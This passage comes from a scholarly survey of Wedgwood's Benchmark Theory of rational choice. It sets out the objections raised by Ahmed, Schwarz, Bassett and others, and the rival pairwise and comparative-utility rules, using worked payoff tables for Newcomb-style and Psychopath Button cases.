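No option on this menu is dominated. To the nearest dollar, one-boxing still scores 333,000 and two-boxing 667. All three future selves still prefer two-boxing by almost exactly 1,000. BT nevertheless recommends one-boxing, because the agent would get two dollars for walking away in a state she can safely ignore.

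Wedgwood's other exclusion rule helps only if she is virtually certain that she won't walk away. His more complicated procedure, which uses a range of benchmarks and eliminates options in rounds, does better. Walking away is not the best option on any admissible benchmark, so it is eliminated in the first round. In the next round, two-boxing beats one-boxing on every remaining benchmark.

The same procedure fails in the Babylon case. Podgorski, crediting Briggs with the general point, raises the payoff for meeting Death in Babylon from −1 to −0.99999999999. Babylon is now better than the other cities if Death predicts Babylon, so it is not dominated. The plain average then requires the agent to choose Babylon. The more complicated procedure permits any of the three cities, since each is best on some benchmark, even if every benchmark must average at least two options. Podgorski objects that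 so small an increase in payoff should not turn an option too insane to consider into one that the agent must take.

Wedgwood could answer that Babylon is also the only ratifiable choice in the altered case. This defence is weak because he rejected ratifiability for handling the Psychopath Button badly. The discontinuity also remains. Replacing the dominance rule with a rule against "nearly" dominated options would require a threshold, and BT has no basis for setting one.

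### Ahmed's two buttons

Briggs's example produces a circle within a single menu, whereas Arif Ahmed found one across three separate choices, each between two options. In *Push the Button* (2012), he argued that if intuition is right about cases like the Psychopath Button, then preferences in another case must violate *transitivity*, the principle that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. He considered that violation untenable and concluded that CDT stands. Ahmed cites Wedgwood's article, but he argues against the intuition that BT was meant to respect.

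In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* (2021), Schwarz describes the version of the argument from Ahmed's 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Button A is the Psychopath Button. Button B also kills all psychopaths and costs a small fee, but pressing it is no evidence that the agent is a psychopath. In the figures below, the fee is one unit, and the agent thinks she is 1% likely to be a psychopath if she presses B or does nothing.

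| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath | Probability of being a psychopath, given this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | −90 | +10 | 1 |
| Press B | −91 | +9 | 0.01 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

BT, with midpoint benchmarks, gives these results for the three pairs:

| Menu | Scores | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A +0.5, B −0.5 | A |
| B and doing nothing | B +4, nothing −4 | B |
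| A and doing nothing | A −45, nothing −4.5 | Doing nothing |

A beats B because it is one unit better in either state, just as two-boxing is always $1,000 better. B beats doing nothing because it is a good bet with a small risk. Doing nothing beats A if Egan's intuition is right.

An agent who follows EDT avoids the circle by choosing B over A, which amounts to paying the fee for better news. An agent who applies CDT with a fixed 1% probability of being a psychopath avoids it by pressing A even when doing nothing is an option. BT rules out both choices, because Wedgwood designed it to agree with CDT about dominance and with Egan about the button. This makes the case more damaging than Wedgwood's own three-box case, where the circle might seem to depend on the particular numbers chosen.

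A common objection to circular preferences is that they leave the agent with no acceptable choice when every option is available, because for each option there is another she prefers. Schwarz reports that Ahmed asks what she should do when she can press A, press B or do nothing. BT gives an answer, but it depends on the exclusion rule. With the plain average, B scores about +2.3, doing nothing −5.7 and A −29.7, so BT recommends B, although all three future selves rate A one unit higher than B. Wedgwood's rule prevents this by excluding B, which A dominates. A then scores −45 and doing nothing −4.5, so BT recommends doing nothing.

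This second answer is hardly easier to accept. If B were the only button, she should press it, for an expected gain of 8. Adding A, which she should not press either, means she must forgo that gain. And if B were slightly better than A in some state of negligible probability, B would no longer be excluded and would rank first again.

### Replies for CDT and for BT

Schwarz defends CDT against Ahmed's argument. He says the argument wrongly assumes that pressing A has the same value in every menu. When the choice is between A and B, a follower of CDT should expect to press A. She should therefore be confident that she is a psychopath, which makes pressing A worth −90. When the choice is between A and doing nothing, she should end up at the balance point, only 10% inclined to press, where pressing A is worth 0. The three comparisons form a single chain only if her beliefs stay fixed, but those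 beliefs should change with the menu.

He also questions why choosing A over B would indicate psychopathy, given that all psychopaths die either way and the only difference is the fee. He thinks the case makes sense only if we assume a strong correlation between being a psychopath and following CDT. This assumption makes the example strange but does not rescue BT, since the assumption is coherent and BT also recommends A.

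Schwarz's reply depends on letting deliberation end in indecision. Ahmed objects that an agent can hardly be 90% confident of choosing one option over another she finds equally attractive, unless she has given up her agency. Schwarz compares her to someone facing two equally good stacks of hay, who can settle on one and be confident of taking it without thinking it better. He also suggests that in an unstable case some process below conscious reasoning may select the act, which would somewhat reduce her agency. Wedgwood cannot borrow this solution, because he wants deliberation to settle on an option.

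Wedgwood can instead extend his defence of menu-dependence to Ahmed's case, since the three pairs are different menus. Within any one menu, BT assigns each option a number, so its ranking is always transitive. On this view, the circle shows only that no single ranking of the three options holds for every menu, and Wedgwood never claimed that one did.

That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why the agent should give up B when A becomes available. CDT, as Schwarz applies it, has the same consequence, since he says that with all three options she should be 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press A. But he can point to a change in her beliefs, because her inclination towards A raises her probability of being a psychopath to 0.1, which gives pressing B an expected value of −1. Under BT, the relevant probability for B remains 0.01 and its payoffs are unchanged.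 Pressing B is as good a bet as when it was the only button, and she should refuse it only because she would have lost one unit less by pressing A, which she should not press either.

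## Schwarz, Bassett and later work: counterexamples and rival benchmarks

In *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, Schwarz objects that BT lets added options matter in many particular cases where they clearly shouldn't. The kind of result that troubles him most is refusing a good bet because a new button has appeared. He does not object that BT violates IIA, because he accepts Wedgwood's point that a new option may sometimes change how two others rank.

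One such case adds an option X to the Psychopath Button. X has a value of −210 if Paul is a psychopath and −10 if he isn't, which lowers the average benchmarks to −100 and 0 respectively. Pressing then scores −90 + 100 = +10 and refraining scores 0, so according to BT, Paul should press a button that he is certain will kill him. Wedgwood's rule against dominated options excludes X, but Schwarz's next case shows why that rule is not enough.

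### A guaranteed $60

An agent can press a red button, a green button or neither. Her twin faces the same choice in another room, and she is confident that the twin will do whatever she does. She can't affect the twin's choice, so it counts as a state of nature.

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Press green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
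| Press neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Average benchmark | 40 | 30 | 100 |

If we treat her confidence as certainty, pressing red scores 5 − 40 = −35, pressing green scores 0 − 30 = −30, and pressing neither scores 60 − 100 = −40. BT therefore recommends pressing green, even though pressing neither button strictly dominates pressing green and she is certain that she will get nothing from green.

The problem is that red's $200 raises the benchmark in the state she expects to be in if she presses neither. When red is unavailable, pressing neither scores +10 and pressing green scores −30. More generally, pressing neither outranks pressing green only if the benchmark for the state where the twin presses neither is less than $60 above the benchmark for the state where the twin presses green, and here it is $70 above.

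Removing dominated options in advance stops BT from recommending green. But Schwarz asks why we may exclude an option that comes out best by BT's own principles when we include it. If BT never favoured dominated options, excluding them early would merely save time. Because BT does favour some, the rule blocks a wrong recommendation without correcting the reasoning that led to it. The rejection of one-boxing also doesn't count in BT's favour, because the same rule removes that option in advance.

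BT's recommendation after the exclusion isn't much better. Only pressing red and pressing neither remain, with benchmarks of 32.5 and 130, so red scores −27.5 and neither scores −70. BT recommends pressing red, which the agent is certain will pay $5, even though pressing neither would pay $60 whatever her twin did.

### A bigger prize for pressing

That last choice has the same structure as another of Schwarz's cases, which has only two options. He raises the payoff for pressing the Psychopath Button when Paul is not a psychopath from +10 to +100. The benchmarks are now −45 and +50. Pressing scores −45 and refraining scores −50, so according to BT, Paul should press.

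To the extent that Schwarz can share the intuition against pressing, it is because he thinks pressing is almost certain to kill Paul. A larger prize that Paul is sure he won't receive doesn't change that.

Moving the benchmark doesn't help either. If it lies a fraction w of the way from the worse payoff to the better one, pressing scores −90w and refraining −100w, so pressing ranks higher for every w above 0. Wedgwood could accept the verdict, because Paul would give up 100 by refraining and lose only 90 by pressing. BT recommends refraining in the original case on the basis of the same comparison of shortfalls. Anyone who thinks Paul should refrain because pressing would kill him therefore has to reject BT's explanation of the case that motivated the theory.

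### Rejecting the only ratifiable option

Schwarz's last table returns to the twins, with these payoffs:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Press green | $5 | $5 | −$40 |
| Press neither | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Average benchmark | 5 | 5 | −10 |

No option dominates another, so the exclusion rule removes nothing. Pressing red is the only ratifiable option. If the agent assumes that she has pressed red, pressing red pays $10, pressing green pays $5 and pressing neither pays nothing. If she assumes that she has pressed green, pressing neither would pay more, and if she assumes that she has pressed neither, pressing red would pay more. EDT also recommends pressing red, and Schwarz says that sensible forms of CDT do too.

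BT scores red at +5, green at 0 and neither at +10, so it recommends pressing neither. The agent then gets nothing, when red would have paid her $10 in the same state. Pressing neither scores well because green would have lost her $40 in that state, which lowers the benchmark to −10. In effect, pressing neither scores higher under BT for avoiding a mistake that she had no reason to make.

Other benchmarks give different results in the two twin cases. The table below lists the scores in the order red, green, neither, with no option excluded from the menu.

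| Benchmark in each state | Guaranteed $60 | Red alone ratifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | −35, −30, −40 | +5, 0, +10 |
| Best payoff (regret) | −55, −60, −140 | 0, −5, −10 |
| Worst payoff (relief) | 0, 0, +20 | +10, +5, +40 |
| Median payoff | −50, −30, 0 | +5, 0, 0 |

Regret gives the right answer in the later case. In the earlier one it puts red first but still ranks green 80 points above choosing neither, so averaging is not the only source of the trouble. Relief ranks choosing neither above green in the earlier case, but makes the same mistake as the average in the later one. The median avoids both mistakes. It is also a natural benchmark to try, because making a dreadful option even worse doesn't change it.

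### Bassett on IIA and dominance

Bassett (*Synthese*, 2015) argues that Wedgwood is committed to both endorsing and rejecting IIA. Wedgwood relies on something like IIA when he says that dreadful options shouldn't affect the choice between two boxes, but he rejects it when a reasonable third option reverses a ranking.

This is too strong as a charge of contradiction, since someone can consistently hold that some options are irrelevant and others are not. But Wedgwood then needs a way to tell them apart that doesn't presuppose BT. Bassett considers the reply that IIA fails only where the choice is evidence about the state. He answers that this begs the question, because Wedgwood's only reason for believing it is that BT violates IIA in those cases. The reply would also fail to answer the objection from dreadful options, because they change BT's rankings only when the choice is evidence about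 the state.

Bassett also corrects a claim about the three boxes. He reports Wedgwood as holding that BT chooses Box A from the full menu wherever the benchmark is set. Suppose that the benchmark gives weight v to the best payoff in each state, w to the second best and the remainder to the worst. The scores are then:

A: 810 − 1,820v − 810w

B: 200 − 1,820v − 810w

C: 180 − 1,980v − 90w

Box A always beats B by 610, but C beats A whenever 72w − 16v > 63, which is Bassett's condition with the boxes under their original names. The second-best payoff must therefore carry more than seven-eighths of the weight. Bassett calls this a relatively small region, but it includes the median, which is the second-best payoff when there are three options. With the median as the benchmark, C scores 90, A 0 and B −610. The correction does not affect Wedgwood's proof that BT violates IIA, because that proof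 rests on the pairs.

Bassett's other main objection is to the exclusion of weakly dominated options, which he thinks is unmotivated and may conflict with game theory. The central concept of game theory is the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own. A small game shows the difficulty. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

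| | Trust | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 10, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Guard | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players trust, neither can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. But guarding weakly dominates trusting, because it yields the same if the other player trusts and one unit more if she guards. Two players who follow Wedgwood's rule must therefore both guard, and they get 1 each instead of 10.

Suppose a player is certain that the other will trust, and her own choice gives her no evidence about what the other will do. CDT then permits her to trust. So does BT without the exclusion rule, since both options score 0. With the rule, BT therefore disagrees with CDT even though the states are independent of the choice. Bassett notes that Briggs's proof that the two theories agree in such cases assumes that weakly dominated options have not been excluded beforehand.

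The conflict is narrow, because with even the slightest doubt about the other player, CDT also recommends guarding. And, as Bassett shows, removing weakly dominated options from a finite game always leaves at least one of the game's original equilibria. Still, Wedgwood can't easily switch to excluding only strictly dominated options, though Bassett thinks that rule would be easier to justify. In Podgorski's case about fleeing from Death, Babylon is only weakly dominated, so BT would again recommend going there.

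Extending the rule to "nearly" dominated options creates the opposite problem. Bassett points out that in a choice between two options, each can be nearly dominated by the other. The Psychopath Button is such a case if we judge each option by the probabilities conditional on choosing it. Whether Paul presses or refrains, his choice is worse than the alternative in the only state he takes seriously given that choice. A rule against nearly dominated options would therefore rule out both of his options.

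Bassett ends with a counterexample to BT and also considers whether Wedgwood could treat ratifiability as a point in an option's favour without requiring it. He replies that Wedgwood would still have to explain why it is permissible to choose an unratifiable option, if doing so means using one's powers badly. Schwarz's last table makes that harder to explain, because there BT requires an unratifiable option even though a ratifiable option with a higher payoff is available.

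### Ten ways to press the same button

The median does well on Schwarz's tables, but it fails when the menu contains several versions of the same act. Suppose that Paul's device has a keypad, that any key will set it off, and that pressing any of them would show him to be a psychopath. With n keys and the average benchmark, the scores are:

Pressing a given key: −90/(n + 1)

Refraining: −10n/(n + 1)

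| Number of keys | Pressing a key | Refraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −45 | −5 |
| 5 | −15 | −8.3 |
| 9 | −9 | −9 |
| 10 | −8.2 | −9.1 |

According to BT, Paul should press a key if there are ten of them. The extra keys give him no new way to affect the world, and each is just as deadly as the original button. But they bring the benchmark closer to the payoffs for pressing, so BT compares each key mostly with other, equally bad keys.

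As with the second envelope, neither the exclusion rules nor treating the copies as one option offers a lasting solution. The regret and relief benchmarks are unaffected, because copying an option changes neither the best nor the worst payoff. The median benchmark fails once there are two keys, because in both states it then equals the payoff for pressing, so pressing scores 0 and refraining scores −10.

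Wedgwood's more complicated procedure, which permits any option that comes first on some admissible benchmark, fails just as easily, even if each benchmark must average at least two options. If there are two keys, averaging the options of pressing each one gives an admissible benchmark on which pressing comes first, so the procedure permits Paul to press.

### Gallow's pairwise rule

A theory can avoid this problem by comparing options two at a time. J. Dmitri Gallow does so in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), which presents the rule as a revision of CDT. In Gallow's view, an agent should ignore news about how good the world already is but consider news about how much her act would improve it.

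To compare options A and B, Gallow takes how much better A is expected to do than B, given that the agent chooses A, and subtracts how much better B is expected to do than A, given that she chooses B. If the result is positive, she has a reason to prefer A, and the larger the result, the stronger the reason. With only two options, the result is twice the difference between their BT scores, so his theory agrees with BT. Gallow credits David James Barnett with showing that Barnett's own pairwise theory matches Wedgwood's in such cases.

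Barnett lets these comparisons determine every preference, even when the resulting preferences are circular. Gallow thinks circular preferences are irrational. On his theory, an agent ranks her pairwise reasons from strongest to weakest and adopts the corresponding preferences in that order, skipping any that would complete a circle with those already adopted. He took the procedure from a voting rule devised by Nicolaus Tideman, and it needs an extra rule for ties between equally strong reasons.

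Gallow designed the theory so that adding options indistinguishable from existing ones would not change its verdicts. On the keypad, refraining beats each key by 80, however many keys there are. Terrible options don't affect the choice between Left and Right either, since they lose to both boxes and don't change how the two compare, so the theory needs no exclusion rule for them.

Its verdicts on the circular cases, worked out from the pairwise figures, are more mixed:

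| Case | Pairwise leads, strongest first | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| Wedgwood's three boxes | A over B 1,220; C over A 900; B over C 200 | C, A, B |
| Ahmed's two buttons | Nothing over A 81; B over nothing 16; A over B 2 | B, nothing, A |
| Guaranteed $60 | Red over neither 85; neither over green 80; green over red 20 | Red, neither, green |
| Red alone ratifiable | Neither over green 45; red over neither 20; red and green tied | Red, neither, green |

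The rule gets Schwarz's last table right. In Ahmed's case, it lets the agent keep the good bet on button B when button A becomes available, which BT with its exclusion rule does not. But A is one unit better than B in every state, so the agent chooses a dominated option. Gallow accepts that his theory sometimes favours such options and argues that they can be rational. Wedgwood could hardly agree, since he rejects one-boxing.

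The theory still violates IIA. It ranks Box B above Box C when those are the only boxes, but C above B when A is also available. It also inherits BT's verdicts on pairs, so it implies that Paul should press when the prize is 100, and it ranks a certain $5 above the guaranteed $60. Those verdicts come from weighing one shortfall against another under conditional probabilities, and a better treatment of longer menus doesn't remove them.

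### Robert's best rival

David Robert changes the other half of the formula. Robert (2024), in *Expected comparative utility theory*, restates a proposal that he first published in 2018 and developed in 2021. He measures an option in each state against the best of its alternatives, leaving the option itself out of the benchmark, and he weights the results by unconditional probabilities:

Score(A) = Σ P(S) × (U(A,S) − the best payoff in S among the other options)

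Robert points out that ordinary regret with unconditional probabilities always ranks options by expected value, because the same expected benchmark is subtracted from every option. In his theory, the benchmark for the best option in a state is the runner-up, and the benchmark for every other option is the best one. An option therefore gets credit for beating the runner-up by a wide margin.

Two equally likely states are enough to show the effect:

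| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected value | Score, A and B only | Score, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | +1 | −2.5 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 3.5 | | −4.5 |

The agent should choose B when C is unavailable and A when C is available, so menu-dependence doesn't require conditional probabilities. BT is menu-dependent because it keeps one benchmark and varies the probabilities from option to option, whereas Robert keeps the probabilities fixed and varies the benchmark.

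Robert recognises the violation of IIA as a potential objection. He assumes that rational *preferences* obey IIA but holds that choices should follow what he calls choiceworthiness, which can rank the options differently, so he can reject IIA for choice. This distinction doesn't help with duplicates. If we add an exact copy of A to the three options, A no longer beats every other option in state 1. Its score falls to −3.5 while B stays at −2.5, so the agent should switch back to B.

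Robert's theory also doesn't help Wedgwood much with Egan's case. When there are only two options and the states are states of nature, Robert's scores rank the options as CDT does, so Paul should do the same thing on both theories.

### Wedgwood's later work

Wedgwood returned to menu-dependence in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* (2017). There he argues that rational choice maximises expected choiceworthiness, which he understands as a kind of objective goodness rather than a measure of the agent's preferences. Robert credits Wedgwood with making choiceworthiness the criterion of choice, but calculates it from preferences.

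Wedgwood's example, adapted from the philosopher John Broome, concerns a career in the army and a career in the church. Neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal, since raising the army salary by $500 would not make the army better than the church. Wedgwood says both careers are rational choices if they are the only options. If the better-paid army career is also available, the church is still a rational choice but the original army career is not. The church therefore ranks above the original army career when all three options are available, but not when only the original two are. Wedgwood concludes that choiceworthiness is relative to the choice situation, and he adds in a footnote that this point helps to solve Newcomb's problem in the way he proposed in 2013.

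The career example makes some menu-dependence look reasonable, but BT involves a more radical kind. In the career case, the new option makes an old one irrational because the new one is a better version of the old, but it never makes an irrational option rational. BT allows added options to do this, since pressing is irrational when there is one key and required when there are ten. In his draft of *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood identifies the principle he rejects with what Sen calls basic contraction consistency, which requires an option that is rational on a long menu to remain rational when other options are removed. The career case satisfies this principle, but the three-box and keypad cases violate it.

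The 2017 article doesn't revisit the benchmark or cite Schwarz or Bassett. It leaves open which probabilities should guide choice and says a complete theory would still need an account of the relevant kind of expectation.

The same issue arises for Wedgwood's "Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics" (2025). This theory calculates an act's expected value for each virtue and adds the results, giving more important virtues more weight. In *Comments on Ralph Wedgwood, "Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics"*, Egan (2023) asks whether the dispute between EDT and CDT returns when the theory calculates these expected values. Because an act may be evidence about background conditions that affect how virtuous it is, Egan suggests that the theory may be open to Wedgwood's own complaint against EDT, that it recommends managing the news.

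Wedgwood's *Published Articles* list runs to 2026, but no title after 2013 indicates a reply to critics of BT or a revised benchmark. A limited search found no such reply elsewhere, and no discussion of the theory from 2025 or 2026.
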